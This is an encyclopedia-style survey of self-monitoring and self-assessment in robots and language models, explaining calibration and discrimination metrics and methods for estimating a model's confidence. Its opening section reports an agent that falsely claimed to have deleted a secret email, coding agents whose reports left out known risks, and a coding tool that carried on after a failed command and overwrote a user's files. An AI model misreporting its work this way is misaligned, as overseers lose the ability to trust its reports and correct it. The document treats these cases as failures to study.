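# Self-monitoring and self-assessment in intelligent systems

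## What machine self-assessment is and what it is for

Machine self-assessment is a machine's judgement of its own performance before, during or after a task. It draws on self-monitoring, in which a system continually observes its own state, progress and errors while it works. Researchers study both in robots, self-driving vehicles and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The subject matters most for agents, systems that take many actions in sequence towards a goal, because people who hand work to them rarely watch each step.

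A case from early 2026 shows how self-assessment can fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several language-model agents their own email accounts and computers, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher gave an agent named Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email account instead, with the researcher's approval. The reset removed only the local mail setup, so Ash lost access to its mailbox while the email stayed on the provider's server. Ash still reported that the password had been deleted. Its owner found the email by looking in the mailbox directly, and then had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The study was designed to find counterexamples, so it shows that such failures happen but does not estimate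 how often.

This case involves problems of both reliability and control. The agent did not notice its error, so nothing prompted it to try another way, and a person who relies on its report has no reason to step in.

The control problem can arise even when the system has the relevant information. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions about the state of 37 programming tasks. A language model recovered 92.7% of the answers from the agent's full record, but only 52.0% from the reports the agent had written for its user. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. In one task, an agent had identified a condition under which a password change could crash a website for some users, but its progress reports did not convey this. A supervisor would have had to know about the risk to ask about it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They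 Author* also describes studies in which people engaged less with an agent's output as a task went on.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also points out that a developer returning to the task reads an account the agent wrote about itself.

Older research on automation treats self-assessment as a matter of delegation. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, argue that someone who delegates a task needs to know whether the machine can do it as intended more than how the machine does it. Without good signals of competence, people may rely on a machine too much (misuse) or switch off one that would have served them well (disuse). Israelsen and Ahmed would judge such signals by what people then do. In one experiment they cite, feedback about a system's performance raised users' reported trust without a corresponding change in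 their behaviour.

Self-assessment also distinguishes degrees of autonomy. Shapira and colleagues use a six-level scale on which a level-two agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks alone. A level-three agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand the task to a person. They place Ash and the other agents at level two.

### Monitoring and regulation

Psychologists use the word metacognition for monitoring one's own thinking and regulating it accordingly. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an examination. The student's task is to read, understand and memorise the material. While doing this, the student also keeps track of how these processes are going and adjusts them.

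Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, turned this into a general scheme. An object level does the work, and a meta-level holds a model of that work. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. Either can occur without the other, since a mechanism can issue commands without any feedback and an observer can have full information about a process but no power over it.

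Good regulation depends on good monitoring. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students later recalled 49% of the items. Most likely, they stopped studying because they felt ready too soon, though Nelson and Narens also want the role of motivation explored.

A road accident shows the same dependence in a machine. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the recall text published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the person forward. Pulling over may be sensible after a glancing blow, but here it caused harm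 because the software had misjudged the impact.

In a language model, the task is harder to separate from the judgement about it. Human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental states that produced the decision. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, caution that a language model may not form such a representation unless it is designed or prompted to do so.

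### Three times and four levels

Roboticists use "proficiency self-assessment" or "competency self-assessment" to mean a machine's judgement of how well it can do a given task in given conditions. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, distinguish assessment before a task (*a priori*), during it (*in situ*) and after it (*post hoc*). Their running example is a mobile robot that collects screws and bolts in a bin and delivers them to a person building gearboxes. Before moving, the robot can predict how long a movement will take and plan again if that exceeds a time limit. While working, it can count failed attempts to pick up a screw and ask for help after a set number. Afterwards, it can compare the predicted completion time with the actual one, which helps it judge the next job.

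Each time for assessment has a weakness. A forecast made beforehand can become outdated if the surroundings or the task change in ways it did not allow for. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) adds that repeating the forecast at intervals wastes computation when nothing has changed, while monitoring features of the machine's current state can reveal a fault but not whether it will affect the outcome. An assessment at the end may come too late to prevent harm. In July 2025, by a user's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. The file moves that followed overwrote all but one of the user's files. A check straight after the first command could have prevented the loss.

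Assessments also differ in depth. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, list four levels:

| Level | What the system produces | Illustration with the gearbox robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A verdict of success or failure | The bin has fallen |
| Scoring | A likelihood of success or a degree of failure | A 30% chance of lifting the bin safely |
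| Explaining | The reasons for the outcome | The gripper is slipping on a wet handle |
| Predicting | A forecast based on past outcomes and their explanations | Wet bins will fail, dry ones will not |

The levels overlap somewhat, since a likelihood of success is already a kind of forecast. The fourth level also uses explanations, which should let a system anticipate failure in conditions it has not met before. An exchange that Norton and colleagues imagine shows the difference between scoring and explaining. The robot warns that it will probably drop the bin, the person asks why its confidence is low, and the robot has to reply in more detail.

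Gautam and colleagues also show how a machine might arrive at an explanation. Suppose a robot on a long mission chooses its actions using a table of probabilities for each action's possible outcomes, and records what actually happens. If the recorded frequencies differ significantly from the table, the robot can conclude that its model of the world is wrong and report that the model may be too inaccurate for the mission. If the frequencies match but a separate check keeps finding the task unfinished, the fault probably lies in the numerical rewards that stand in for the goal. The robot can then ask a person to demonstrate the task and infer better rewards from what it observes.

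A claim that a machine is proficient is incomplete unless it states the conditions it covers. Gautam and colleagues tie such a claim to a goal, an environment and a system, where the system is the machine's sensors, moving parts and computing resources. A robot may be proficient at a task on a dry floor with all its sensors working, but fail when one camera is out. The conditions multiply quickly, since three faults that can occur in any combination give eight configurations of the machine, before any change in its surroundings.

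### What self-assessment is not

Outside evaluators can measure a system's performance, for example by testing a model on questions with known answers. In self-assessment, the system judges its own performance using the information available to it, often before anyone knows the right answer. Evaluators still need to check the self-assessment's calibration (whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate) and discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures). A system might have an advantage over an outside judge if it had privileged access to its own workings. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that language models predict their own behaviour better than another model's, which some researchers interpret as a sign of such access.

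Self-correction is part of regulation, and a program can do it without assessing itself. For example, it might rewrite every answer once, whether or not the answer is good. A program can also assess an answer without correcting it, as when it flags a doubtful one for a person. The literature often doesn't distinguish correction from assessment. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that papers on language models often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on an output and then revising it, which only loosely fits the psychological meaning.

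Self-assessment does not require consciousness either. Anyone can compare a stated confidence of 80% with results, whether or not the system that produced it is conscious. Nelson and Narens similarly treated people as imperfect measuring devices of their own mental processes. They compared introspection to a telescope that a specialist in optics examines to learn both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. Steyvers and Peters describe a similar approach in animal research, where rats wait longer for a reward after decisions in which they are more confident, so researchers can use waiting time as a confidence report.

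### From hardware tests to language models

Machines checked their own hardware long before people discussed machine proficiency. Engineers built test circuits into aircraft electronics. Since the early 1980s, personal computers have run a power-on self-test of memory and other components before loading an operating system. Such a test compares a part with a fixed specification, so it can detect a failed memory chip but not a flawed plan.

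Psychologists also adopted the feedback loop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an early version called TOTE (test, operate, test, exit), in which a system compares its state with the intended one, acts on any discrepancy, and compares again until none remains. In 2001, IBM brought a similar loop to large computer installations and called it autonomic computing. A supervising program would monitor a server, analyse the readings, plan a change and carry it out, while people set only the policy.

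Robots posed a further difficulty because they work in surroundings that no engineer can fully specify. By the mid-2010s, robotics researchers were training models to predict when a vision system would fail. Around 2020, work on proficiency by Gautam, Norton and their colleagues, partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, widened the focus from single components to whole tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, research on metacognition in language models gathered pace from 2023.

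### How language models write and learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. These probabilities estimate which text is likely to follow, and they are only indirect evidence of which answer is true. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence from them or ask the model to state its confidence in words, and the two measures may differ.

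A language model becomes an agent when software runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model generates its closing report the same way it generates the commands, token by token, and nothing in that process forces the report to match the record of what the commands did.

Language models first learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next token. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and may receive a number called a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward often arrives only at the end and comes from human ratings, a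 second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as a software test.

The choice of reward directly affects self-assessment. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never does worse than declining to answer. Norton and colleagues describe a reward that treats correct decisions, wrong decisions and refusals separately. With 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, an attempt with probability of success *p* has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. Answering is then better than declining only when *p* is above one half, so the learner benefits from being able to tell whether it is.

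## Defining and scoring a self-assessment

A statement such as "I am 70% confident" means little until someone specifies what event the 70% refers to, who will determine whether it happened, and what decision depends on the number. The same system can look well or badly calibrated depending on these choices.

### The event, the answer key and the decision

The event being assessed may be a single step, an answer or a whole task. Suppose the gearbox robot needs ten actions in a row to deliver a bin, and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The delivery then succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A robot that reports 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated about its steps, but it would be badly overconfident if it gave the same figure for the delivery. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent states at each step the probability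 that the whole attempt will succeed. The agent predicts the final outcome because that has a clear meaning, while "this step is correct" does not when several different actions may be acceptable at any moment of a long task.

A self-assessment also needs a definition of success, which for Norton and colleagues includes the goal, the conditions, a time limit and a standard that depends on the context. An observer can mark "the robot will deliver twenty screws in the right bin within ten minutes" as true or false, whereas "the robot will deliver the bin" is too vague to score.

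Someone then has to mark the system's performance. For robots, Norton and colleagues suggest a set of experts who label behaviour as proficient or not under an agreed coding standard. Studies of language models can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers often use a program that compares each answer with a reference, and the program's mistakes affect the result. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) ran four small open models through 224,000 question-answering trials. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was about its errors. However, the marking program often rejected right answers that sat inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had wrongly rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marking,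 the accuracy of one model, Mistral, rose by 13.3 percentage points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third. The perfect inverse ordering between accuracy and informativeness weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right.

The third choice is how the score will be used. For example, suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and succeeds on 42 (70%). It reports 50% confidence on the other 40 and succeeds on 12 (30%). Under the reward described earlier (1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 for declining), a task is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 50%. Reporting 90% instead of 70% does no harm here, because the task is worth attempting at either figure, but reporting 50% instead of 30% makes attempting and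 declining look equally good when attempting all 40 of those tasks would lose 16 points. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, argue more generally that confidence needs to be well calibrated only near the value at which the decision changes. This holds for one decision with known stakes. If several people will use the same number for different purposes, it needs to be well calibrated across the whole range.

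### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. An evaluator sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |mean confidence − success rate|

For the 100 tasks, this gives 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.20, so stated confidence differs from the success rate by 20 percentage points on average.

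The ECE depends on how the tasks are grouped. Hathidara uses ten groups of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). Suppose the system had said 10% instead of 50% on the 40 harder tasks. Its errors would be just as large, but it would now be underconfident on the harder tasks and overconfident on the others. An evaluator who then put all 100 tasks in one group would compare a mean confidence of 58% with a success rate of 54% and report an ECE of only 0.04. Chance also affects the ECE. If the true success rate on the harder tasks is 30%, the observed rate on 40 of them could easily be anywhere from 16% to 44%, so even a perfectly calibrated system will usually have an ECE above zero on a sample this small.

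The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1 ÷ number of cases) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 42 successes at 90% contributes 0.01, each of the 18 failures at 90% contributes 0.81, and each of the 40 tasks at 50% contributes 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails. The total is 25 over 100 tasks, so the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a system that assigns 50% to every task.

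The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of success. If a task has probability *p* of success and the system states confidence *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². Lower scores are better, and stated confidence affects only the second term, which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% gives an expected score of 0.25, while stating 70% gives 0.21. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome lacks this property. With the same 70% chance, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so a system scored this way would do best to exaggerate.

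AUROC measures discrimination alone. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of successes above a confidence threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one success and one failure

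The example has 54 successes and 46 failures, which make 2,484 pairs of one success and one failure. In 1,176 of them (42 × 28), the success was rated 90% and the failure 50%. Another 1,092 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore (1,176 + 546) ÷ 2,484, or about 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5.

Changing the labels shows how far the three scores can diverge. The last row of the table is a case from Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, in which a system gives 100% confidence to everything it gets right and 99% to everything it gets wrong.

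| What the system says on the same 100 tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the easier group, 50% on the harder | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% on the easier group, 30% on the harder | 0 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 54% on every task | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 100% on successes, 99% on failures | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The system that always reports 54% confidence has a perfect ECE because 54% is the overall success rate, but it cannot tell any task from another. The original system can, yet its Brier score is slightly worse because its calibration penalty outweighs its credit for separating the two groups. Its score of 0.25 consists of the penalty of 0.040, minus the credit of 0.038, plus 0.248 for the unpredictability of a 54% success rate. Given enough past results, an engineer can relabel the confidence values to remove the penalty without changing the other two terms, so poor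 calibration is often easier to fix than an inability to tell tasks apart. Relabelling that keeps the values in the same order does not change AUROC.

Marking errors can also distort AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors unrelated to confidence add noise without favouring any method, while errors that correlate with confidence bias the comparison between methods. Its main example is answer length. One common confidence measure is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added token. A checker that counts words shared with a short reference answer also tends to penalise long answers, so confidence can appear to predict correctness when both scores are reflecting length. In the 100-task example, if the 12 successes at 50% confidence had long answers and the checker marked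 them all wrong, AUROC would rise from 0.69 to 0.84 without any change in the system.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods under seven checkers and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the checker. Answer length, used as a confidence score, performed comparably to real methods under checkers based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with people on a sample of 450 answers. Using them does not fully solve the problem, because a model that supplies both the confidence score and the judgment may make the same mistake in both.

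### Accepting only the confident cases

A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors remain if a system acts only when it is confident enough, which is often what matters in practice. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The evaluator ranks the cases by confidence, accepts them from the top down, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. In the example, accepting only the 60 tasks at 90% confidence gives a risk of 30%. Adding half of the remaining tasks, picked at random because they are tied, raises the expected risk to 40%, and accepting everything raises it to 46%. With perfect discrimination, the risk would stay at zero up to 54% coverage. For the system that always reports 54% confidence, the curve is flat at 46%, because dropping tasks at random doesn't lower the expected risk.

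Norton and colleagues describe the same idea for robots as an accuracy-versus-rejection curve, which a designer can use to choose the share of tasks the robot should refuse.

A good curve can come from skill at the task, from discrimination (being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones), or from both. Cacioli measured how accuracy changed when each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Llama-3-Base rose from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma-2 from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama-3-Base gained more because its confidence was more informative, but Gemma-2 remained more accurate because it had started well ahead. A third model, Llama-3-Instruct, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, overtaking Gemma-2. Llama-3-Instruct would therefore be the better choice for a service that may decline half its questions, even though Gemma-2 is more accurate when both answer every question.

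A cruder test asks the model to keep or withdraw each answer instead of giving a confidence value. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) scores this test as the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. If the system in the 100-task example withdrew everything it had labelled 50%, it would withdraw 28 of 46 failures and 12 of 54 successes, a difference of 39 percentage points. Among 20 models, the ranking by this difference was roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th on accuracy and second on this difference. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in each of five test sets, even though nearly all its answers were right.

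The difference gives no information about other thresholds, and it becomes unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93 points on one set of 88 questions, but it answered 97.7% of them correctly, so the figure depends on about two wrong answers. The reversed ranking therefore needs confirmation on harder questions, where strong models make enough errors for a proper test.

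### Separating insight from skill

Another weakness of AUROC as a measure of self-knowledge is that it tends to rise with skill at the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain this with an extreme case. Someone who guesses at random between two options is right half the time but has no information about which guesses are right, so their confidence can't separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. As they get better at the task, they have more evidence to base their confidence on, so AUROC can rise without any improvement in how they use that evidence.

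Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks with two possible answers. In one of the tasks Servajean and Servajean use, a language model has to say whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The theory supposes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for a deletion. The amounts form one bell curve for altered sentences and another, of the same width, for intact ones. The model answers "deleted" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d'* ("d-prime") and measures skill:

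*d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, *d'* is z(0.84) − z(0.16), which is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A bias towards one answer moves the cut-off and changes both rates, but in theory it does not change *d'*.

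In this theory, confidence is a second judgement about the same evidence. An ideal observer would be more confident the further the evidence lay from the cut-off, so for any value of *d'* the theory predicts how often such an observer would give high confidence to right answers and to wrong ones. Meta-*d'* is the *d'* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Since the two measures share a unit, an evaluator can divide meta-*d'* by *d'*. If *d'* is 2 and meta-*d'* is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. They call the ratio metacognitive efficiency, to distinguish it from sensitivity (their term for discrimination) and bias (how high confidence is overall).

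Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had real but imperfect insight into their errors. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, in line with its *d'*, but its ratio did not, which suggests that the changes in AUROC reflected its skill at the tasks. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative.

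The ratio also has limits. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data. To check validity, Rahnev altered a few confidence ratings, lowering some on right answers and raising some on wrong ones, and all 17 measures fell as they should. But none had every desirable property. Many still depended strongly on task performance, and most gave unstable results when the same people were tested again. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) found the same instability in the meta-*d'* ratio at the usual number of trials, along with a weak remaining dependence on skill. This instability is a serious problem for comparing individuals. It may matter less for language models, which can answer thousands of questions, though more trials do not remove the dependence on skill.

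Most of these measures also apply only to two-choice tasks, which is a more serious restriction. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't offer two options, so there is no *d'* to divide by. Servajean and Servajean note that evaluators can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, at the risk of breaking the theory's assumptions. Cacioli rejects this, arguing that both halves of the ratio then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1 however well the model judges its own answers. This objection seems decisive for free-form answers, because a ratio that barely changes cannot measure how good those judgments are.

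Cacioli instead measures the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that is removed by knowing the confidence. This is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. It is 0 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when correctness can be determined from confidence. For the 100 tasks it is about 0.11 with either set of labels, and it is 0 for the system that always says 54%. Cacioli's four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of trivia questions. The measure works for any kind of task, but it doesn't compare a model with an ideal observer of equal skill, and in this study it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

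### What a pooled score hides

All the scores so far treat the 100 tasks as separate. Suppose instead that they are ten jobs with ten attempts each. On six of the jobs, the system always reports 90% confidence and succeeds seven times in ten. On the other four, it always reports 50% and succeeds three times in ten. Every total is the same as before, so the AUROC over all attempts is still 0.69. But the confidence never varies within a job, so it can't show which attempts at that job will fail. It only distinguishes easier jobs from harder ones.

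This matters when a program has to choose among several answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models answer each question many times and took a vote in which more confident answers counted for more. They compared four ways of obtaining the confidence. To score them, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence:

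Within-question discrimination = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence ÷ all right–wrong pairs from the same question

The best-calibrated method, which asked the model for a 0 or 1, had an ECE of 0.005 after adjustment. It ordered 52.2% of the pairs correctly and needed only 10% fewer answers to match an ordinary vote. The most useful method, which used the probability the model gave to its answer being true, had a worse ECE of 0.030 but ordered 62.3% of the pairs correctly and needed 46% fewer answers. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, within-question discrimination ranked all four methods in the same order as their reductions in the number of answers needed.

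For agents that report confidence at every step, the step number can also make the AUROC misleading. If one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30, every step after the tenth belongs to the failed attempt. A rule that lowers confidence at each step, based only on the step number, would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on these 40 steps.

Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in several ways. The pooled version compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one. The between-task version replaces each confidence value with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the strictest version also requires the same step number. As a baseline, Hathidara runs the same calculations on the step number alone, ranking earlier steps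 higher. The table gives the results for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household chores, before any self-assessment training.

| Steps compared | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of the step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure, all steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Any success with any failure, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Same task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.750 |
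| Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Counting steps separates successful from failed attempts better than the agent's self-assessments do, which have a pooled AUROC of 0.740. Comparing only attempts at the same task doesn't remove the step count's advantage, because failed attempts at a task still tend to run longer. When the step number is also held fixed, the step-count baseline drops to 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The agent scores 0.633 on these comparisons, which reflects some real ability to tell a promising attempt from a failing one. The agent is much better at judging tasks. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 within them. Its self-assessments may be good enough for deciding which tasks to give it, but they offer little help in deciding whether to abandon an attempt under way.

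The stricter comparisons need more data because they can use only tasks with both a success and a failure. Only 20 of Hathidara's 128 tasks qualified, so the within-task figure of 0.606 had a 95% interval of 0.515 to 0.696. Having many steps does not make up for having few tasks, because all the steps of one attempt share a single outcome. Treating them as independent makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Hathidara avoids this mistake in the intervals for this test by resampling whole tasks.

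## Obtaining a confidence estimate

A confidence value for a language model's answer can come from the answer's token probabilities, the model's own statement of confidence, the variation among repeated answers, or the model's internal activity. The choice often depends on how much access the user has to the model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, note that companies offer many leading models only through interfaces that hide their internal values. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare methods by the access and resources they require, and the table adapts their comparison.

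| Method | What it needs | Cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Nothing extra |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few more words |
| Probability of "True" | Probability of one token | One short extra question |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | *k* answers instead of one |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and a second model to compare meanings | *k* answers and the comparisons between them |
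| Classifier on activations | Internal values, and labelled examples for training | Almost nothing once trained |
| Ensemble | Several models | One run of each model |

### Token probabilities

The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It needs no extra run of the model, but it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which for an answer of *L* tokens is:

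Length-normalised probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*)

Both answers then score 0.9. However, averaging can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If nine tokens of a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, which gives the year, has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.84. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison using models that accept images and text, found that the most uncertain token predicted errors better than the average over all tokens.

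Token probabilities measure confidence in a wording rather than in the fact it expresses. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. The most likely answer scores only 0.5, although all three name the same city and their probabilities add up to 1.

### Asking the model

An engineer can ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct and extract the number with a program. This works with any model and takes little enough computation to repeat at every step of a long task. The usual failure is overconfidence. In the comparison using multimodal models, 80.7% of the readable replies gave the highest possible confidence whether or not the answer was right, and 9.6% of all replies contained no readable number. Using larger models did not solve either problem. Wang and Zhang suggest that the number may reflect a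 style of communication learned in training. Lin and colleagues add that stated confidence may match the success rate over many answers without reflecting the model's internal state for any one of them.

Some prompts make the model consider alternatives. Wang and Zhang describe one that asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including a probability for "none of the above". Another method, DiNCo, rates competing answers separately and then checks whether the ratings are compatible. If a model gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 80%, the total is 170%, which is impossible because at most one can be right. Dividing by the total reduces the confidence in "Canberra" to 53%. DiNCo then averages this figure with a measure of agreement among repeated answers.

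In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a method in which the model judges whether its answer is true or false instead of stating its confidence as a number. The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, with an instruction to classify the answer as true or false. The probability of the token "True" is the confidence estimate. If the interface hides token probabilities, the second prompt can be repeated to measure how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes this variant.

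P(True) usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than a stated percentage does. In the multimodal comparison, its average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters report the same pattern for measures based on token probabilities in general, which suggests that models contain information about their errors that their stated percentages leave out.

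P(True) is weak because the same model does the work and the checking, so one false belief can produce both the wrong answer and a confident "True". Liu and colleagues cite evidence that different models, on different tasks, make false statements with high certainty. The extra question also may not improve on the token probabilities of the original answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-checking did better than the average log-probability of the tokens, but not always better than the summed log-probability.

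### Agreement and semantic entropy

A program can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to judge it. The program asks the same question ten times, with random token selection switched on, and counts the answers. If six of the ten are "Canberra", the confidence in "Canberra" is 60%. Steyvers and Peters note the similarity to a theory of human confidence, in which certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind. The method multiplies the computation by the number of answers, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as can happen with a widespread misconception.

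Counting also requires a rule for when two differently worded answers are the same. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, supplies one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the steps. After collecting the answers, a program uses a second language model to test whether each answer in a pair implies the other. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same group. The program then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

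Semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group)

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The calculation is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide. If the four answers outside the largest group all had different meanings, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

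Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it has the same value whether the system returns the majority answer or a minority answer. Because it is not a probability, someone has to compare it with past results to find out what success rate corresponds to a value such as 0.90 nats. It can also be high simply because a question has many correct answers. For example, a model asked ten times to name an Australian city could give ten different correct answers.

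Deciding what counts as the same is harder for an agent. Lin and colleagues point out that differently written database queries may return the same result, and that identical commands may have different effects if the environment has changed in between. Whether two actions are equivalent depends on the task, so a model that compares the meanings of sentences cannot determine it.

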